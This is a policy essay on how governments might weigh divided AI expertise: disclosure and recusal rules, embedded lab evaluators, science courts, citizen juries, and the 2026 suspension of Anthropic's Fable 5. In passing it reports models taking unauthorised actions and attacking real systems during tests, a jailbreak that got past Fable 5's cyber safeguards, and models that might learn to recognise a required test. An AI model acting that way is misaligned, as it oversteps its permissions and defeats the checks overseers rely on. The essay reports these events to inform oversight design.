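| World Health Organization | It discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
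| IPCC | Declarations are confidential, and a standing committee reviews them |
| UN Panel | Its first report included no individual declarations |

Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to follow the European Medicines Agency and publish declarations of interest. They also want a standing committee with the power to act on those declarations. Under the IPCC's approach, only a committee reads the declarations, so people may admit more. But outsiders then have to trust the committee, and the UN Panel has not yet earned that trust.

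Medical experience suggests that disclosure rules often fail. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 Danish guidelines. More than half of the 254 authors had conflicts, but only one guideline included a statement about them. Stricter policies can fail too. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* found that, of 41 organisations that required most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts, 25 had issued a guideline in which most members disclosed ties to industry.

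Indirect ties are especially easy to miss. Kanter and Mankowitz studied the people who speak for the public on FDA committees (*Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, 2026). At 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one of these representatives was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11% of the meetings, the group had received money from the maker of the drug under review. The committees often didn't disclose these ties. Kanter and Mankowitz point out that the FDA's form covers such ties in a section headed "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form.

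An AI body could easily repeat this mistake. A researcher at a charity may have no shares or consulting fees, but the charity may depend on grants from a lab's investors. The form should therefore cover who funds the member's organisation, as well as the member's past jobs and fees, since many AI researchers move between labs, charities and government. Hayes notes in *Financial Conflicts of Interest at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* that the FDA doesn't routinely publish past ties, and cites an analysis in which 27% of 385 meetings had a voting member with a past tie.

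Even complete disclosure shows only that a bias is possible. A minister who learns that a panellist owns shares in an AI lab still has to guess how far to discount the advice. After the FDA asked advisers for more detailed disclosures in 2002, they almost always provided them, but Lurie and colleagues found little change in how many had conflicts or stepped aside.

### Stepping aside

Recusal, in which a member with a conflict sits out a decision, deals with the bias directly. It works best for decisions about a single company. The UN Panel could have asked its Microsoft member to sit out the brief on OpenAI and still had 39 experts. Recusal works badly for general rules. A testing requirement for all frontier models would affect Google, Meta and Microsoft at once, so every member who worked for any of them would have to sit out the decision.

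Recusal can also remove the person the committee most needs. An FDA committee once had no heart specialist at a meeting on whether a diabetes drug harmed the heart, partly because its only one had a conflict of interest. An AI committee on model security could similarly lose the only member who had protected a frontier model from theft.

US law allows for this. It bars advisers from matters in which they have a financial interest, but an agency can waive the ban if its need for the adviser outweighs the risk. When the National Academies' experts examined the system in the early 1990s, the law covered even a single share, and the FDA had to consider waivers for almost every meeting. One of them suggested ranking interests by how much they threaten impartiality. He worried more about an adviser's own interests than an employer's, more about current payments than past ones, and more about shares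 whose value depended on the decision than about a fee already paid.

By that standard, a professor whose university has a research contract with Google could probably take part in most decisions. An engineer who owns shares in Anthropic should sit out any decision that could delay one of its models. An agency could publish the ranking in advance so that it wouldn't have to argue about each case and couldn't relax the standard for its favourites.

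### Witnesses without a vote

Another solution is to let company employees give evidence but not decide what follows from it. The FDA adopted a version of this in April 2025. Employees of the companies it regulates may still attend committee meetings and present their views, but they may not serve as members unless the law requires it or, in rare cases, nobody else has the necessary expertise. BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’* explains that the change was smaller than it sounds because company representatives had never had votes and a 1997 law requires committees to include them.

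Two proposals for the UN Panel were similar. The Global Digital Justice Forum wanted to bar industry-backed members but let the panel consult companies on clear terms, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. Oxford's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* recommended creating a separate council where companies could describe new risks, and allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. This would give the panel more of the companies' knowledge, though three such experts could easily dominate a working group of six.

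Witnesses choose what to volunteer, so the panel needs members who know which questions to ask. The panel should also require witnesses to declare their interests. Lurie and colleagues found 47 cases in which companies had flown members of the public to FDA meetings to speak, and at least 32 in which a patient group had taken money from a company that the meeting could affect. If a panel on AI hears from a charity, it should know whether a lab funds the charity.

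For most bodies that write AI rules, letting company employees advise but not decide is better than banning them completely. An employee can explain how a monitoring system works, how often it fails and what it would cost to improve. Members without a stake in the company can then decide whether the failure rate is acceptable. This also answers the charge that experts with a financial interest are writing their own rules, which disclosure alone doesn't.

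### People who can check the companies' claims

A panel that can't check what a company's witness tells it still depends on the company. Governments can employ their own testers, as the UK AI Security Institute does. Its staff watched Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions on the internet, so the government didn't have to rely on Anthropic's description. But many of the people who can do this work come from the labs and may hope to return to them. A government could require testers to sell their shares and wait a year before joining a company they have tested. Such a rule may leave the government with few applicants, though, if it pays much less than the labs. Government testers can also produce findings that are never published, as the US testing centre shows.

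The newest approach places independent evaluators inside the labs. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower publishing rights. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

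These evaluators could learn things that a panel couldn't learn from published reports, such as whether employees had raised concerns about a model before its release. They also have a new conflict of interest, because an evaluator who embarrasses a lab may not be invited back. Pham-Kanter found that advisers with ties to several competing drug companies showed no clear bias towards any one of them, which offers some reassurance. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it depends less on either, though it might still come to share the industry's outlook.

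METR also differs from bank examiners in that the labs chose it and agreed the terms with it. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose them or ask them to leave. Even a short delay in reporting could matter if the company releases the model in the meantime, and a small redaction could hide a detail that a regulator needs. A legislature could fix much of this by giving approved evaluators a legal right of entry and requiring them to send the full report to a public testing body on the day they send it to the company.

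## Could a science court settle contested questions about AI?

Evaluators with a legal right to enter a lab and read everything could still disagree about what the evidence means. One proposal for settling such disputes is a science court, a public hearing in which experts argue opposite sides of a technical question before neutral judges. The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz suggested it in 1967 because he distrusted scientific advisory committees, the usual method. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), he thought that committee members often had preconceived ideas and that the public couldn't hold them to account.

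### Kantrowitz's procedure

Kantrowitz was concerned with "mixed decisions", in which a government has to combine unsettled science with political or moral choices before scientists agree. He wanted to separate the science from the politics and the judges from the advocates, and to publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a standing group of judges. A year later, a task force that he chaired under President Gerald Ford worked out the details:

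1. The court turns a policy dispute into questions of fact. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, a memoir by a member of the task force, gives an example from nuclear power. Scientists have no special wisdom about how many cancers a society should accept in return for electricity, but they may be able to say how many cancers a given dose of radiation would cause.
2. Interested groups apply to argue each side, and the court chooses between them much as a government agency chooses a contractor.
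3. Each advocate states the facts that support their case, and the opponent says which of them they accept.
4. The advocates cross-examine each other on the rest. A referee, who is a scientist with a lawyer's advice, keeps order.
5. The judges decide which of the disputed statements are correct. They are established scientists from neighbouring fields, because people who work on the disputed question usually have a view of it already.
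6. The court publishes the statements both sides accept, its findings on the disputed ones, and the questions that nobody can answer yet. It may suggest research, but it gives no advice on policy.

According to Martin (1977) in *Proposed "Science Court"*, a science court's findings would stand only until new evidence arose. The task force had "no illusions" that its procedure would reach the truth, but it hoped to give governments a defensible technical basis for decisions that couldn't wait.

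### What became of it

About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. Mazur recalls that the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the plan's best-known critic, ended up endorsing a trial. By January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed one too. But Jimmy Carter took office that month, and his administration let the plan drop, although he and Ford had both supported the principle during the election. Kantrowitz later complained that politicians didn't want an institution they might not be able to control.

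The best chance of a full trial came in Minnesota, where farmland protests had made a high-voltage power line a political problem. In early 1977 the state's new governor suggested a science court. A mediator opened negotiations between the electricity companies and the line's opponents, but the two sides never agreed on a procedure, and the attempt had ended by the spring of 1978. Critics said this proved the idea unworkable, while supporters said the dispute was already too far advanced. Kantrowitz pointed to a different case, in which just the threat of a science court had brought doctors together to discuss routine breast X-rays for women under 50. The medical societies then changed their recommendation.

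Mazur tried the early steps at Syracuse University, on the question of whether the electromagnetic fields around power lines harm health. The leading scientists on the two sides had appeared at the same regulatory hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Mazur asked the two scientists who saw a hazard to list their factual claims. Their opponents replied that the claims were vague and untestable. The two scientists then revised the list, and their opponents found it much better. Mazur stopped there because he had shown that the factual issues could be isolated.

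Mazur found in this and a few other small trials at universities that the sides disagreed about much less than they had thought, but that nobody could answer the remaining questions, usually for lack of data. He therefore concluded that the court didn't need judges, only a referee to help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed on. He also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted a hearing and the winning side never did.

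The lawyer Thomas Field (2000), in *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*, is less sure that a science court can do without judges. People who benefit from the status quo have little reason to bargain unless they might lose something, so it may matter that a third party can publicly declare their evidence inadequate. The two lessons conflict here, because removing the judges would take away a reason for them to participate.

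### Why advocates might find more than a neutral investigator

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives the standard economic argument for relying on biased advocates when a government could hire one impartial expert, and *Information Acquisition* (Stephenson, 2011) explains it in plain terms. Looking for evidence takes effort. If the evidence points both ways, the government will probably do what it would have done anyway, so an investigator who wants to influence the decision has wasted that effort.

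Suppose a minister will leave the rules for an AI model unchanged unless the evidence points one way. A search for evidence of danger has a 50% chance of finding some, and so does a separate search for evidence of safety. Each search takes the investigator 20 units of effort. The minister pays the investigator 100 units if the findings change the rules in either direction, and the investigator has to report everything.

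An investigator who makes one search has a 50% chance of the reward, for an expected gain of 50 − 20, or 30. Searching on both sides doesn't improve the odds, because the rules then change only if exactly one search succeeds, which also has a 50% chance. The expected gain falls to 50 − 40, or 10, so the investigator stops after one search and the minister hears evidence from at most one side.

Now suppose the minister hires two advocates and pays 100 units to whichever one gets the rules changed in their favour. Each has a 25% chance of winning, since their own search must succeed and the other's must fail. The expected gain from searching is 25 − 20 = 5 units, so both search. The minister pays 50 units on average in either case, but gets twice as much searching from the advocates.

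*Conflicting tasks and moral hazard* (Hoppe and Kusterer, 2011) reports an experiment on tasks that conflict, meaning that effort on one reduces the chance of success on the other. Both tasks received effort significantly less often when one person was in charge of both than when two people had one each.

Advocates also have drawbacks. Stephenson notes that they may hide or distort useful evidence, or duplicate each other's work. The argument for using them can also fail when pieces of evidence are useful only together. Suppose a legislature would act only if a company's test results and its customers' experience supported the same conclusion. An advocate who could investigate just one of these might not bother, because the other advocate would have no reason to supply the rest of the evidence.

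The economic argument for advocates is that paying people to win makes them work harder, but the AI camps don't lack effort. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration worked hard without being paid to win. Advocates would add most where the evidence exists but takes work to find, as in a company's records of its own tests.

### Four objections

Critics such as the physicist Barry Casper and the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin doubted that anyone could separate facts from values. Casper argued that even choosing the important questions involves political judgement. Mazur replied that the separation had never caused serious trouble in practice. At one hearing he describes, people could discuss whether chemicals leaking from a waste site had made the neighbours ill without discussing what the government owed them. A court can therefore phrase a question factually, but Casper's point about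 who chooses the question still stands.

Separating facts from values is also harder in AI than it was for leaking chemicals. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks well-known arguments about AI risk into factual, definitional and evaluative premises. It classes Marc Andreessen's premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof as evaluative, and his premise that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary as factual. But whether a claim is extraordinary depends on what someone already regards as normal, and the two camps disagree about that. A court couldn't rule on what counts as extraordinary, though it could test Andreessen's more specific claim that the doomsday argument contradicts itself by imagining AI that is both brilliant and easily derailed by bugs.

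A second objection is that most disputes have more than two sides. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is unknowable, or who cares more about discrimination, would have no advocate in a hearing between the concerned and sceptical camps. Stephenson points out that a hearing can have three or more advocates. Judges can also find that both sides are wrong. But every extra advocate lengthens the hearing, and formal hearings are already slow. One that Field mentions, on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5% or 90% peanuts, took over ten years and produced more than 7,700 pages of transcript. An AI model would be obsolete long before then, so a court for AI would need a strict deadline.

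Other critics argued that adversarial hearings put winning ahead of the search for truth. The legal scholar Abraham Sofaer called the procedure "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth, because it puts due process and fairness ahead of whether a claim is valid. Gertner and Sanders (2018), in *Alternatives to Traditional Adversary Methods of Presenting Scientific Expertise*, write that people often see such hearings as fairer than judge-led hearings but less accurate, especially when experts testify.

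Recent experiments in which AI systems argue before human judges give some support to both sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they heard two opposed AI advocates, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after they heard one AI adviser. But the adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, so the experiment doesn't show that two advocates are better than one honest expert. The advantage of two advocates was also much smaller, and possibly due to chance, among people who distrusted mainstream views of COVID-19. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks such as needless jargon moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it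 was right. Scientists acting as judges might resist such tricks better, but neither experiment tested that.

Finally, a company could use a hearing to manufacture doubt, since even a finding that nobody knows the answer might be enough to delay a rule. The best protection is for the legislature to decide beforehand what happens if the court can't settle the question. US law already allows something similar for substances that may cause cancer. Field quotes a Supreme Court ruling that lets an agency make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists support them, even if that risks protecting people too much.

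Companies can usually afford better advocates as well. *Searching for evidence* (Gössl, Kusterer and Wambach, 2019) models this imbalance mathematically, with a firm and a regulator that can each investigate three aspects of a case. The firm has more at stake and investigates all three, while the regulator may find the contest so lopsided that it investigates none. If the legislature rules out one aspect, the regulator has a better chance and may start looking for evidence. The judge can then make better decisions despite hearing about fewer aspects. This is a reason to keep questions narrow when an AI lab faces a university group, though public money for the university group would also help.

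### Pamuk's citizen jury

The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk wants to revive the science court but let ordinary citizens decide. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, an interview about her book *Politics and Expertise*, she calls Kantrowitz's version elitist because only scientists took part. She also thinks people can't sensibly debate the science separately from the decision it will inform.

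Her court would start with a policy question, such as whether to have a strict or a looser lockdown during a pandemic. Scientists would defend each option and question one another about their evidence and its uncertainties. A jury of randomly selected citizens, who would bring their own political beliefs, would then recommend one of the two policies. This largely avoids the objection about facts and values, because nobody has to separate the two.

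Pamuk argues that false unanimity damages trust in science more than open disagreement does. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, senior US health officials all told the public that masks didn't help, while scientists argued about the evidence in private. Pamuk thinks hearing only one side made people distrust the advice when the officials reversed it in April 2020. An open argument also lets people see what both sides accept. For example, people who watched scientists argue about vaccines would notice that neither side called them useless.

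Pamuk accepts that her court would need a public that knows more about science. The case of Sally Clark, a British lawyer whose two baby sons died suddenly, shows how people without that knowledge can miss an expert's mistake. *Redesigning the Science Court* (Sevier, 2014) recounts how an expert told the jury at her murder trial that the chance of two such natural deaths in one family was 1 in 73 million. He had multiplied the chance of one such death, 1 in 8,543, by itself. That is correct only if the deaths are independent, but shared genes or surroundings could make a second death more likely. The jurors, the lawyers, the judge and several appeal judges all missed the mistake, and Clark spent more than three years in prison.

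A jury on AI could hear the same mistake. If a company has three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time, its advocate might say that all three fail together only once in a million attempts. That estimate would be far too low if a model capable of getting past one safeguard could usually get past the others. In Pamuk's court, an opposing scientist could point this out, which is an advantage over Clark's trial, but the jurors would still have to decide whom to believe.

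Sevier thinks the earlier science courts failed because their designers pursued accuracy and neglected legitimacy, which he ties to people's sense of having a voice. In his experiments, people preferred a court that combined advocates with a more active, investigating judge, and rated it more accurate and more legitimate. These ratings are evidence of what people would accept, but they don't establish whether the court's verdicts would be right.

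### A hearing on safety tests

No government appears to have held a science court on AI, but some recent proposals include parts of one. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends putting AI systems "on trial". A developer would argue in writing that its system is safe, independent experts would write a "risk case" against it, and the regulator would read both. The government could pay for the experts' work to balance the two sides.

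*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a supporter of independent testing, describes a division of labour similar to Kantrowitz's. Independent organisations would test AI products, and the US testing centre, working with other agencies and outside experts, would decide how much risk is acceptable. A Lawfare proposal for labs to set up internal courts is less similar, because those courts would interpret the rules that models follow rather than settle disputed facts.

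A good subject for a first hearing would be whether developers' safety tests predict how a model will behave after release. The hypothetical hearing below uses real evidence.

In Kantrowitz's version, the referee would first narrow the question, for example to whether models that take fewer unauthorised actions in tests also take fewer in their first six months of public use. A lab's head of testing could argue that they do, and an outside evaluator could argue that nobody has shown this. The judges might be a statistician, an aviation safety engineer and a psychologist who studies whether job tests predict performance at work.

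The outside evaluator could first calculate how likely the lab's tests are to miss a rare harm. Suppose a model does serious harm once in every 100,000 tasks. A lab that runs 1,000 tests has a 99% chance of seeing no serious harm, but if customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will do serious harm about ten times a day. The evaluator could also ask about the lab's red team, the people it pays to attack the model in search of weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't show that the risk is low. The results can depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attacks it runs and which tools the model can use.

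The lab's advocate would have good questions too. The evaluator would probably cite Claude Mythos 5, whose behaviour Anthropic's checks before release had not predicted. Under cross-examination, the evaluator would have to admit that the break-in happened during a hacking exercise, so it reveals little about ordinary customers' use. The judges' report might look like this:

| Statement | Proposed by | Result |
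|---|---|---|
| A thousand clean tests can't rule out harm that occurs once in 100,000 tasks | Evaluator | Both sides accept it |
| Tests show fairly well whether a model is able to break into computers | Lab | Both sides accept it |
| If a red team finds nothing serious, the risk is low | Lab | The judges reject it |
| The Mythos 5 incident proves that tests don't predict ordinary use | Evaluator | The judges reject it |
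| Models that behave better in tests also behave better after release | Lab | No finding, because too few models have comparable figures from before and after release |

A regulator most needs to know whether the last statement is true, and the court couldn't settle that, but it could ask for the missing figures. Labs could publish how often they expect each new model to take unauthorised actions in its first six months, and independent evaluators could later compare the forecasts with what happened. After ten or twenty models, a second hearing might reach a finding.

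In Pamuk's version, the jury would choose between policies. One policy might let a lab release a model to everyone once it passes the lab's own tests. Another might limit each new model to 10,000 users for three months while evaluators watch how it behaves. The jury would hear the same scientists, but it could also consider how much people would lose by waiting and who would suffer if the tests were wrong. Two jurors could agree that nobody knows how well the tests work, yet vote differently because one wants quicker access to medical advice and the other fears a cyberattack.

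The jury would produce a recommendation even when Kantrowitz's judges could only say that they didn't know. However, the recommendation would depend on who happened to be picked. If 60% of the public would vote for the limited release after hearing the evidence, a random jury of 15 would still vote against it about one time in five. With 101 jurors, that would happen about one time in fifty. Whoever wrote the two options would also have a lot of power, since a juror who wanted a one-month limit, or no release at all, couldn't vote for that.

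### What a verdict could add

Eight weeks of structured debate in 2023 barely changed either camp's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, so a hearing lasting a few days probably wouldn't change them much. But a science court's report is for legislators and the public, who can learn from it even if the hearing persuades neither advocate.

A science court would reveal little about the chance of catastrophe itself. Mazur's experience suggests that the judges would make no finding, because the data don't exist. A verdict would be worse. If five judges voted three to two that the risk is above 1%, the result would depend on who the judges were, as with any other expert body, but it would sound more certain than it is because it came from a "court".

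Narrower questions are more promising, especially those about evidence that a company already has. The list of accepted facts would be useful even without a verdict. A panel can compile such a list by seeking consensus, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading AI research conference organise this work. But panel members can agree on a vague sentence that leaves out their dispute, as the UN Panel's members may have done. An advocate who expects cross-examination has more reason to object to the sentence and ask what it means.

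The main practical problem would be getting AI companies to take part. In Mazur's trials, the winning side was always reluctant to participate, and AI companies are winning now because they can release models based largely on their own tests. They also control most of the evidence. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that the US testing centre works through voluntary agreements with developers, so a company that disliked the questions could withhold its records. For a useful hearing, a legislature would have to give the court the power to demand test records. The legislature could also let the regulator assume the worst about any claim a company refused to defend.

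## Who should choose when the experts cannot agree?

A law that lets a regulator assume the worst about claims a company has not defended determines in advance who loses when the facts stay unclear. Somebody has to make that choice, but it doesn't have to be a panel of experts from one camp. In June 2026, a few senior US officials made a similar choice in an afternoon.

### Executive discretion: the June 2026 export order

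On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that let developers volunteer their most advanced models for up to a month of government security checks before release, as AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which was available only to a few trusted partners, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

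Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past some of the safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

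The next afternoon, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Just after 5 pm, a letter arrived from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model, even inside the United States. Trump had agreed to act, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had disabled both models for everyone.

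The main evidence was Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the code. Anthropic had an obvious motive to play the problem down. But Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, a security executive Anthropic had shown the report to, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. Before the order went out, engineers could have checked whether weaker models did equally well.

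Officials had other worries too. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the jailbreak, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 organisations that weren't on the government-approved list. These may have been good reasons, but Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, so outsiders had little to assess.

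Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington and trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Officials let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. DW reported that his letter cited Anthropic's promise to look for security risks and deal with them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

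Speed is the best argument for leaving such decisions to the executive. If the jailbreak had given every user the hacking skills of Mythos 5, waiting for a committee could have been disastrous, while needlessly halting a safe model deprives its users of it for a few weeks. The main weakness is that officials acted without a published standard, on whatever information happened to reach them by phone. They had also been fighting Anthropic for months over a Pentagon contract, so other companies couldn't tell whether the order was about safety or politics. And the argument was about what customers might make the models do. Later that summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real systems during its own tests. As far as the published accounts show, nobody had raised that danger when the order was being debated.

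### What a legislature can settle in advance

In its statement on the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a "statutory process" based on technical facts. A legislature could create that process, and the simplest statute would openly choose a camp. It could tell an agency to assume that the chance of catastrophe this century is at least 5%, or forbid it to consider catastrophe at all. Voters would know whom to blame, and the rule would get its authority from an elected body's vote, as Estlund's requirement allows. But legislators who can't tell which camp is right would be guessing, and the agency would have to follow their guess until they amended the law.

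A legislature could decide what happens while the experts disagree. Suppose a lab wants to release a model, and a board of nine has to judge whether it will break into computer systems without being asked. Two members are convinced that it will, three are convinced that it won't, and four think the evidence doesn't show either. If blocking a model requires a majority to find it dangerous, only two members vote to block and the lab releases it. If releasing a model requires a majority to find it safe, only three vote for release and the model stays blocked. The board's opinions are the same under both rules, but the outcome changes with the burden of proof, because the four undecided members in effect vote for whichever default the legislature chose.

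A law with a trigger might restrict any model that takes an unauthorised action in more than 10 of 1,000 runs of a government test. The board's nine members would then have to judge whether the testers had run the test properly and which actions counted, rather than predict the model's behaviour. People from both camps could often agree on those questions. The board would also have to allow for chance. A model that misbehaves in 1.2% of runs on average is over the limit, but it would pass about one time in three. With 10,000 runs and a limit of 100, it would pass only about one time in thirty.

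Now suppose the model fails and the restriction lapses after six months unless the board renews it. The board must then decide whether the evidence, including anything new, justifies another six months. If renewal takes a majority, the two members who were sure of the danger need three more votes. If the permission to sell the model lapses instead, the lab needs a majority to renew it. Sceptics should therefore prefer restrictions that expire, while concerned experts should prefer permissions that expire.

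The weakness of all three devices is that AI changes faster than legislatures can act. A model may learn to recognise the test named in the statute, or the test may miss next year's main danger. Legislators also have to write the trigger with advice from the same divided experts and from the companies it will bind.

### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

In 1976, biologists disagreed about the dangers of recombinant DNA, and Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for it. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, responded by combining a deadline and a trigger with a panel of citizens. On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council also asked for a review board.

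A letter from the City of Cambridge (1976) explains how the city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board's members. Some people had suggested supporters and opponents of the research, with a few neutral citizens. Sullivan thought the two sides would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. Others wanted scientists, but the board existed because scientists disagreed, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. So he chose local residents, including a former mayor, a structural engineer and a public health nurse. They weren't all new to the subject. One was a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, and another, the academic Sheldon Krimsky, was close to Science for the People, a left-wing group that had criticised the research.

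The nine members spent five months cross-examining experts from both sides, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. *Asilomar Goes Underground* recounts that they required the research to be safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". Yet in January 1977 they recommended allowing it at the second-highest level of containment, with precautions beyond the national guidelines. Laboratories would have to use bacteria that rarely survive outside the lab, test the modified organisms for antibiotic resistance, and try to check whether any were living in their workers' guts.

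The council passed these rules 9 to 0 on 7 February. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) also banned experiments that the NIH classed as more hazardous. If the NIH later moved an experiment to a lower class, a new city committee still had to approve it.

Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that the biologists George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board. Wald said it had "exercised sober judgement". Meselson's one reservation was that the required precautions would have been enough for even riskier experiments, and later evidence suggests that he was right. The delay lasted seven months, but it mostly affected MIT, because Harvard's laboratory wouldn't have been ready before May anyway.

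The board didn't end the argument. When the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge a few years later, a former board member said that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened". Biogen came anyway, partly to be near Harvard and MIT and partly because its managers thought the dispute there was over, while neighbouring cities might still impose any kind of rule.

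Laypeople could do this job because they didn't have to work out which biologists were right about the chance of an epidemic. The NIH's containment levels gave them a range of choices between a ban and free permission. Daniel Hayes, who chaired the board by the end, said its extra precautions came from other groups' reports. The citizens decided how cautious to be, using options that experts had designed. An AI panel would need a similar range of options, and it would need to work faster, since Mythos 5 came out in June 2026 and had a successor by September. Sullivan also picked the members himself, so a different city manager could have picked members who would reach a different verdict.

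### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Choosing members by lot takes that power away from the appointer. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes a project that brought together 40 randomly selected citizens from French-speaking Switzerland and surveyed 734 residents. The assembly identified five major issues and made 20 proposals, mainly about privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. Participants warned that AI may be developing too fast for politics and urged the authorities to act without delay. Both camps could accept most of this, so the project is weak evidence of how citizens would handle a dispute between the two camps.

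Others want assemblies to do more. A British project's report, described by the University of Edinburgh, recommends a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes one that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both labs and governments. That independence is also a difficulty, because no government would have to obey the assembly. And if its members were 1,000 people drawn in proportion to the world's population, only about 40 would be American, although many of the leading labs are American.

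*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* gives assemblies the narrower task of saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear in pursuing it. Members can take their time because they don't have to diagnose an urgent technical incident. Pamuk's jury would go further and choose between policies after hearing scientists argue. In both designs, somebody still selects the experts who brief the citizens, and an organiser who invited only one camp could strongly influence the result.

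### What a poll can show

Polls are a cheaper way to ask people what they want. A poll might find, for example, that most adults think AI is developing too fast, and that most are somewhat or very concerned that it could threaten human survival.

Such answers would be good evidence about people's priorities, and a legislator could reasonably cite them to justify putting the burden of proof on developers, but they wouldn't show which camp is right. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs or fake videos, and "somewhat concerned" could describe a person who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% or at 20%. People might also answer differently if the questions mentioned the drawbacks of a slower pace. A larger sample wouldn't settle a technical question either, just as polling every resident of Cambridge in 1976 couldn't have shown whether the modified bacteria were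 dangerous.

### Boards with seats for each camp

Sullivan rejected a board of supporters and opponents, but the idea has some appeal for AI. If a law reserved four seats for each camp and gave the ninth to a neutral chair, neither camp could write the rules alone, and each could challenge the other's reading of a test. But if the camps voted as blocs, the chair would decide every split vote, and the fight over appointments would become a fight over that one seat. If passing a rule took six votes, it would need support from at least one member of each camp. Without that support, the board would deadlock and the default would apply, so the outcome would again depend on the burden of proof.

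Somebody also has to decide who belongs to which camp. Trade unions and employers' associations have members who can elect representatives, but the concerned and sceptical camps have no membership lists. If a minister sorts the candidates, the minister can fill the sceptics' seats with the most worried sceptics available. If candidates sort themselves, they can claim whichever label has a vacancy. Reserved seats also penalise members for changing their minds, because a member appointed as a sceptic who comes to think the danger is serious no longer qualifies for the seat.

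### Does every alternative also choose a camp?

A defender of delegation can reply that all of these arrangements also favour one camp, but with less knowledge behind the choice. The officials who stopped Fable 5 took a side on how dangerous it was. A burden of proof favours one camp whenever the evidence is unclear, and having no law leaves the decision to the labs. On this view, if a government can't avoid choosing, it should at least leave the choice to people who understand the subject.

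The reply is right that no arrangement is neutral. It is also right about technical facts, as the June order shows. Officials would have learned more from a few days of testing than they did from their phone calls. But the reply wrongly assumes that choosing a default means believing one camp's estimate. A legislator who thinks the sceptics are probably right can still make labs prove that their models are safe, because she fears a mistaken release more than a mistaken delay. People who don't expect a fire buy insurance for the same reason. Knowing how neural networks work doesn't make anyone better at deciding which mistake is worse. The Cambridge council made a choice of this kind and earned the respect of scientists on both sides, but this is only one case, and the council had a ready-made scale of precautions to work from.

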